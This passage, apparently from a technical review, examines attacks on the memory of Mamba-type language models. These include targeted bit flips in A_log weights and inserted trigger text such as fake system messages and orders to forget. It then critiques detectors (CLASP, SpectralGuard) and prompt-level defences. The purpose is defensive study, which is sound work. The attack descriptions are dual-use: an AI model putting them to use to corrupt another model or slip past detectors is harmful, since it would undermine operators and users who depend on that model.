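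| Model | Format | LAMBADA | PIQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 16-bit | 74.6% | 73.3% | 18.9 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 8-bit weights and activations | 54.7% | 71.8% | 22.2 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 4-bit weights | 73.4% | 72.5% | 23.6 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 16-bit | 78.3% | 74.5% | 16.3 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 8-bit weights and activations | 77.6% | 74.0% | 19.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 4-bit weights | 76.0% | 73.3% | 9.9 |

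Most losses are small, except that the smaller 8-bit model lost 20 points on LAMBADA. Rounding the activations, the network's intermediate values, may have damaged the smaller model's short-term memory, but the larger model lost less than a point in the same format. The perplexity of 9.9 is also suspicious, because rounding should not improve a model's predictions by 40 per cent.

### Flipped bits

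A memory fault can flip a stored bit. An attacker can also cause such faults deliberately, and Das and colleagues searched for the most damaging ones. In Mamba-1.4B, flipping one chosen bit reduced LAMBADA accuracy from 74.64 per cent to 0 and raised perplexity from 18.94 to 3.75 million. The bit was in the last layer's A_log, the parameter from which Mamba computes A = −exp(A_log).

A bit flip in A_log can make an entry decay more slowly or more quickly. An entry with A = −16 is stored as 2.77. Flipping the sign bit changes A to −0.0625, so at a step size of 0.02 the entry keeps 99.9 per cent of its content per token rather than 73 per cent. An entry with A = −2 is stored as 0.69. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies the stored value by 65,536, and the entry then loses all its content at each token.

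Das and colleagues do not report which kind of change ruined their model. Excessive growth is more likely, because the last layer has about 65,000 state entries and losing one should hardly matter, while one very large entry could dominate the layer's output.

Forgetting alone also cannot explain some of the scores. Mamba-1.4B scored 18 per cent on PIQA after the flip, and an attacked Mamba-2 model scored 0, although guessing gives 50. The attacked models may have produced invalid outputs, or the scoring may have failed. On language tasks, all the accuracies after the attack are consistent with a sample of 150 questions, but many of the accuracies before the attack are not, so the two probably come from different sets of questions. The paper also gives the number of flips needed in Mamba2-2.7B as 9 in the table and 32 in the text.

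This fragility is not specific to recurrence. In Mamba-2, the most sensitive parts were outside the transition matrix. Two bit flips reduced the accuracy of the hybrid model Hymba-1.5B on LAMBADA from 82.2 to 30 per cent, and *SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy in ordinary large language models after a single chosen bit flip.

Random bit flips are the right baseline for accidental faults, and they usually do much less harm than targeted ones. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), up to 64 random flips reduced four language models to guessing in at most 12.5 per cent of runs. When the flips were confined to the few parameters stored at high precision, they did so in at least 81.5 per cent.

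Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, tested random flips in MedMamba, a model that classifies medical images. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy fell by about 5 points after one flip and 47 after sixteen. On blood-cell images, it fell from 97.6 per cent to 93.3 after one flip and 28.4 after sixteen. The average loss of 5 points could arise if one flip in sixteen lowered accuracy by 80 points and the others had no effect, so it does not show that every flip does slight damage.

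### Telling the causes apart

| Failure | What changes | What happens to memory | Does it end with the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A few tokens | Old content shrinks and new content replaces it | Yes |
| Over-long text | Only the length | Old content accumulates and interferes | Yes |
| Recency bias | Nothing | Old content shrinks | Returns in other long texts |
| Over-smoothing | Nothing | States at different tokens become alike | No, it is built into the model |
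| Missed storage | Nothing | The fact barely enters the state | Returns in similar texts |
| Quantisation | Precision of weights or activations | Small errors recur at every token | No |
| Flipped bit in a weight | One stored number | Old content may vanish or accumulate | No, it lasts until someone reloads the weights |

Failures that end with the text do so because the model normally starts the next one with an empty state.

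A memory test such as RoBench-25 can give two heads the same low score for opposite reasons. Suppose each head stores a value of 1. One keeps 1 per cent of it and has an error of 0.08 from other content, while the other keeps all of it and has an error of 8. In both heads, the error is eight times as large as what remains of the value, so the value would be equally hard for a later layer to recover.

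Placing a second fact after the suspicious text would help separate the causes. If a trigger has only erased old content, the model should still recall the new fact. If the state is overfull, the model may recall neither fact. If a weight is damaged, the model may fail even on a short new prompt. The experimenter would also need the step sizes to distinguish erasure from missed storage. Large steps after the first fact point to erasure, and small steps at that fact suggest that the model never stored it.

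## Can collapse be detected or prevented?

An operator can screen incoming text for attacks on a model's memory, or change the model or the prompt so that an attack does less damage. Two detectors, CLASP and SpectralGuard, score well on the attack text in their main tests. It is less clear whether they detect memory loss or only unusual wording. Among the preventive measures, a reminder placed just before the question has the most direct evidence from a language model, but its benefit is small.

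The F1 scores reported for both detectors combine recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### CLASP

CLASP (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) checks documents before a language model reads them. It runs each document through Mamba-2.8B, regardless of which model it protects, and uses the outputs of Mamba's layers to classify every token as harmful or harmless.

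To choose what to measure, they compared these outputs on clean text and on text containing triggers. Thirteen entries of the output vector ranked among the 32 most active noticeably more often in text with triggers, mostly in the last six of the 64 layers. CLASP records these entries in the layers where the difference appeared, which gives 45 numbers per token. It adds 14 summary statistics, such as the mean and the length of the vector, for each of 26 layers. XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, then turns the 200 most useful of these numbers into a score for each token. CLASP classifies a document as malicious if any token scores above a threshold.

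Le Mercier and colleagues tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés in three versions: unchanged, with one or two of 15 hand-written triggers inserted, and with harmless decoy sentences in the same places. In the main test, the classifier had seen the triggers during training but not the résumés. Harder tests left one trigger or a group of five out of training.

| Triggers left out of training | F1 by token | F1 by document |
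|---|---|---|
| none | 95.9% | 99.3% |
| one at a time (average) | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| orders to forget | 78.2% | 94.3% |
| fake system messages | 80.7% | 98.3% |
| special markers and claims of deletion | 78.7% | 82.2% |

Le Mercier and colleagues report a score of 91.6 per cent for structurally new triggers, which is the average of the last three document scores. This average probably overstates how well CLASP recognises new triggers, because half of the attacked résumés contained two triggers and recognising either one was enough to flag the document. If the triggers were paired at random, about half of the résumés with a new trigger also contained a familiar one. In the hardest group, CLASP flagged 82.6 per cent of attacked résumés. If it flagged 99 per cent of those with a familiar trigger, it flagged at most about two thirds of those without one.

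Le Mercier and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each test using the test data, which favours the detector. An operator facing a new attack has no labelled examples to set a threshold with. The researchers warn that a threshold chosen on known triggers will miss more of the new triggers.

The CLASP paper argues that CLASP cannot simply memorise the triggers, because it classifies each token without looking at its neighbours. But Mamba's output at each token already depends on the preceding text, so the classifier could still learn patterns specific to known triggers.

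Screening an average résumé of 1,268 tokens takes about 1.2 seconds with a graphics processor and 32 processor cores. The reported graphics memory use of under 4 gigabytes is surprising, since the weights of Mamba-2.8B alone take about 5.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

### Are CLASP's triggers harmful?

Le Mercier and colleagues say they checked on RoBench-25 that every trigger was harmful and every decoy harmless. But the decoding fault in RoBench-25 caused the apparent effect of at least two triggers, a fake system message and the end-of-document marker on its own. After correction, the fake system message had no statistically significant effect on Mamba, and the end-of-document marker has no usable score.

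The fault does not change how well CLASP recognises these texts, because its labels depend on which text was inserted and not on how much the model forgot. It does weaken the claim that CLASP detects damage to memory. The decoys cast further doubt on that claim. In the revised RoBench-25 paper, Le Mercier and colleagues report results for many of the same texts, each based on 240 answers:

| Text inserted | CLASP's label | Loss of accuracy in points |
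|---|---|---|
| claim that the earlier text was unsafe and deleted | harmful | 7.5 |
| claim that the earlier text was safe and kept | harmless | 5.4 |
| claim of a temporary memory failure | harmful | 3.3 |
| claim that everything was remembered | harmless | 2.9 |

The last two differ by a single answer, and the second text did more damage than the third. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they don't justify treating one text as an attack on memory and the other as harmless. CLASP's training labels may therefore train it to ignore some text that impairs memory.

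### SpectralGuard

SpectralGuard runs inside the protected model. In its simplest form, it computes one layer's spectral radius at each token and keeps the last ten values. If the lowest of these falls below a threshold, SpectralGuard stops the model before the state changes again.

In the main detection test on Mamba-130M, this version barely separated attack prompts from harmless ones. Bonetto reports that it flagged 70 per cent of the attacks and 67 per cent of the harmless prompts, with an F1 of 0.62. Half of the prompts were attacks, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.67.

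A second version measures all 24 layers. It records the average radius, its variation and the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, then combines them with logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight and turns the total into a probability. This version flagged 245 of 250 attacks and 15 of 250 harmless prompts, which gives a recall of 98 per cent, a false alarm rate of 6 per cent and an F1 of 0.96. Bonetto does not say whether these 500 prompts were split into training and test sets. If the classifier was tested on the prompts it learned from, these scores are too high.

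Measuring all the layers increased the running time by about 15 per cent, from 350 to 402 milliseconds, when generating 100 tokens for each of 32 texts on a consumer graphics card. The arithmetic takes negligible time, so most of the delay probably comes from extracting the measurements.

Bonetto also compares SpectralGuard with simpler detectors, but some of those results are impossible. A filter that flags text to which the model assigns a low probability reportedly caught 31 per cent of attacks with 2 per cent false alarms. With equal numbers of attack and harmless prompts, its precision would be 94 per cent, not the reported 42. The comparison of thresholds lists 3 per cent false alarms at a threshold of 0.20 and none at 0.25, which is also impossible because the higher threshold must flag every prompt that the lower one does.

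Scores for SpectralGuard fall against an attacker who knows how it works, and Le Mercier and colleagues did not test CLASP in this way.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of SpectralGuard's test prompts were attacks, but in most applications the share would be far smaller. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 prompts would include 100 attacks. The 24-layer version would catch 98 of them and wrongly flag 5,994 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only 1.6 per cent of its 6,092 alarms would be correct.

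The same calculation gives CLASP's false alarm rates from its reported precision and recall and the share of documents with no trigger, which was two thirds.

| Detector and test | Recall | False alarm rate | Real alarms, if 1 item in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralGuard, one layer | 70% | 67% | 0.1% |
| SpectralGuard, 24 layers | 98% | 6% | 1.6% |
| CLASP, familiar triggers | 99.4% | 0.4% | 20% |
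| CLASP, hardest new group | 82.6% | 9% | 0.9% |

A detector with nearly perfect recall would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be real. SpectralGuard's test used 250 harmless prompts, too few to measure such a low rate, because a single false alarm would give a rate of 0.4 per cent.

CLASP had the most trouble with semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I" and words such as "System" and "Answer". Le Mercier and colleagues warn that such false alarms could affect some groups of job applicants more than others, and recommend that a person review flagged résumés. At a rate of one attack in 1,000, that person would find four false alarms for every real attack, even with familiar triggers.

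### Do the detectors sense collapse or unusual text?

The main test of SpectralGuard cannot show that SpectralGuard detects collapse, because the shuffled attack prompts had almost the same average radius as the harmless text. The 24-layer classifier must have used some other difference, most likely the disordered wording. If an attack lowered the radius from 0.98 to 0.32, as Bonetto reports elsewhere, a simple threshold between those values would detect it.

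In the hybrid model Zamba2, SpectralGuard reached an F1 of 0.89, but that test had no control for unusual wording either.

CLASP's test is better designed because its decoys have the same format and position as the triggers, so the classifier must rely on more than the presence of an odd sentence. But most of the decoys differ from their triggers in meaning (a promise to remember instead of forget, for example), so CLASP may have learned to detect language about forgetting. This would fit one of its common errors, which was to flag the word "Write", although it appears in none of the triggers. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that Mamba associates writing with overwriting, because opening a file to write often erases its contents.

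An experimenter could separate the two explanations by measuring how much each text makes the model forget, then checking whether the detector's score predicts that loss. The harmless texts should include program code, tables and several languages. Even a perfect detector of erasure would raise some false alarms, because a model may usefully clear its state when one document ends and another begins.

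Parmar proposes a more direct check, which is to plant known words in the text and test whether the model can still recall them. A failure would show forgetting, whatever its cause. The operator could run the check on a copy of the state to avoid disturbing the main task. However, a planted word may survive in a slow channel while a more important fact is lost, and in a hybrid model the attention layers may supply the word after the recurrent layers have lost it. Parmar reports no test of the method.

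### Which preventive measures have been tested?

| Measure | Tests under attack in the studies discussed here |
|---|---|
| Limit on step size or decay | None on language models |
| More attention layers | Existing hybrids, but no comparison that changes only the number of attention layers |
| Reminder just before the question | Mamba-2.8B and other language models |
| Warning at the start of the prompt | Mamba-2.8B and other language models |
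| Repeating the facts themselves | None on language models |
| Training against perturbed input | Image classifiers and a time-series forecaster |

### Limiting how fast a layer can forget

The most direct remedy would be to cap the step size. With A = −1 and a cap of 0.1, every token would leave at least 90 per cent of the old state, and a six-token trigger would leave at least 55 per cent.

But the cap would also slow useful forgetting. Reducing the state to 1 per cent after a document ends would take about 46 tokens, whereas an uncapped layer can do it in one token with a step size of 4.6. In Mamba, the step size also controls how much of the current token is stored. In the gated form of the update, a step size of 0.1 stores less than 10 per cent of the input. The cap could therefore harm recall, since Yarden and colleagues found that larger step sizes at the relevant digits helped Mamba-2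 recall a phone number.

A cap on the step size protects some entries much better than others. With the cap, an entry with A = −16 would still keep only 20 per cent of its content from one token to the next. A minimum on the decay factor itself would protect every entry equally, but it would remove the fast-forgetting entries that the model may need for short-term information. Restricting decay too much could also hurt retrieval, since DeltaNet, which has no decay, was much worse than Gated DeltaNet at finding a number in a long text.

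Gated DeltaNet computes decay and writing strength separately, so a limit on decay need not weaken writing. With such a limit, the layer could still erase stored associations by replacing them one by one. The limit also would not stop a long attack, because even if at least 99 per cent of the state remains after each token, 1,000 tokens can reduce it to 0.004 per cent.

Bonetto offers a mathematical guarantee of a different kind, a bound on how much the radius can change when the step size changes:

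|ρ_1 − ρ_2| ≤ L |Δ_1 − Δ_2|, with L = ‖A‖ exp(Δ_max ‖A‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, and Δ_max is the largest step size allowed. With ‖A‖ = 1 and Δ_max = 10, L is about 22,000, so the bound shows only that lowering the radius by 0.01 requires changing the step size by at least 0.00000045. A much tighter bound is available for Mamba. If the slowest entry has A = −1, the radius is e^(−Δ), whose slope is never steeper than −1, so the step size must change by at least 0.01. Neither bound limits what an attacker can do with text, because a single token may change the step size by far more than either minimum.

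Methods that limit perturbation growth can worsen forgetting. Parmar's penalty on slow decay and Thapliyal's constraint on a text classifier both favour layers that lose old information faster. A developer who wants to prevent both problems would need to test memory and robustness together.

### More attention layers

Attention layers can compensate when recurrent layers lose information, but they use the extra memory that recurrent layers were designed to avoid. Training otherwise identical models with different numbers of attention layers would show how much protection each additional attention layer provides.

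### Reminders and warnings in the prompt

Changing the prompt is easier than changing the model. Le Mercier and colleagues tested two defensive instructions on RoBench-25. One, at the start of the prompt, told the model to ignore any later instruction to forget. The other, just before the question, told it to remember the abstract with a given title. The table shows Mamba-2.8B's skill scores, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

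| Instructions | No trigger | Average over seven triggers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| reminder | 0.275 | 0.165 |
| warning | 0.192 | 0.120 |
| both | 0.208 | 0.119 |

The reminder raised the score under every trigger, by an average equivalent to about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. Mamba still answered only about 58 per cent of the true-or-false questions correctly.

Warning the model in advance lowered its score when there was no trigger, and it reduced the average benefit of the reminder. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the warning made performance worse, possibly because extra text distracts the model. Used without the reminder, however, the warning raised the score under five of the seven triggers. It is therefore a poor choice for ordinary prompts but may give some protection during an attack.

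The reminder contained only the abstract's title, so it could not restore facts that the state had lost. It may have helped Mamba retrieve facts still in its state, or it may have made the question clearer. Pythia, which has no recurrent state, also scored slightly higher on average with the reminder.

Repeating the facts themselves after the untrusted text should help more, because the model can store them again. An operator can easily repeat a fixed instruction, such as a rule about which files an assistant may open, but long documents are harder because the operator must know in advance which facts will be needed to answer the question.

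If a service keeps the hidden state between requests, an attack could also affect later conversations. Parmar recommends keeping a separate state for each user and resetting it at the start of each session. This would protect other conversations, but not the one in which the attack occurs.

### Training against perturbed input

Developers could also insert triggers during training and reward the model for answering correctly despite them. Work on other kinds of model suggests this may not work reliably. Qi and colleagues note that a model can overfit to the altered examples used in training and then fail on new ones. They designed adaptive scaling to bring the outputs for clean and altered inputs closer together without this overfitting.

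Anand and Pappas framed the training of a forecasting model as a game in which the forecaster moves first and the attacker then chooses the most damaging change that a detector would miss. They also showed that an attacker without access to the forecaster could build effective attacks by exploiting its nearly linear response to small changes, so keeping the weights secret would not have protected it.

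Parmar suggests training against disturbances at the frequencies that a layer amplifies most. This suits layers with fixed matrices, but a Mamba layer has no fixed set of such frequencies, because its matrices change with the text.

For a language model, the main risk is that training teaches it to recognise particular trigger phrases rather than to protect its memory. A fair test would use new kinds of trigger and check that the model can still forget when it should, for example when a later sentence corrects an earlier one.
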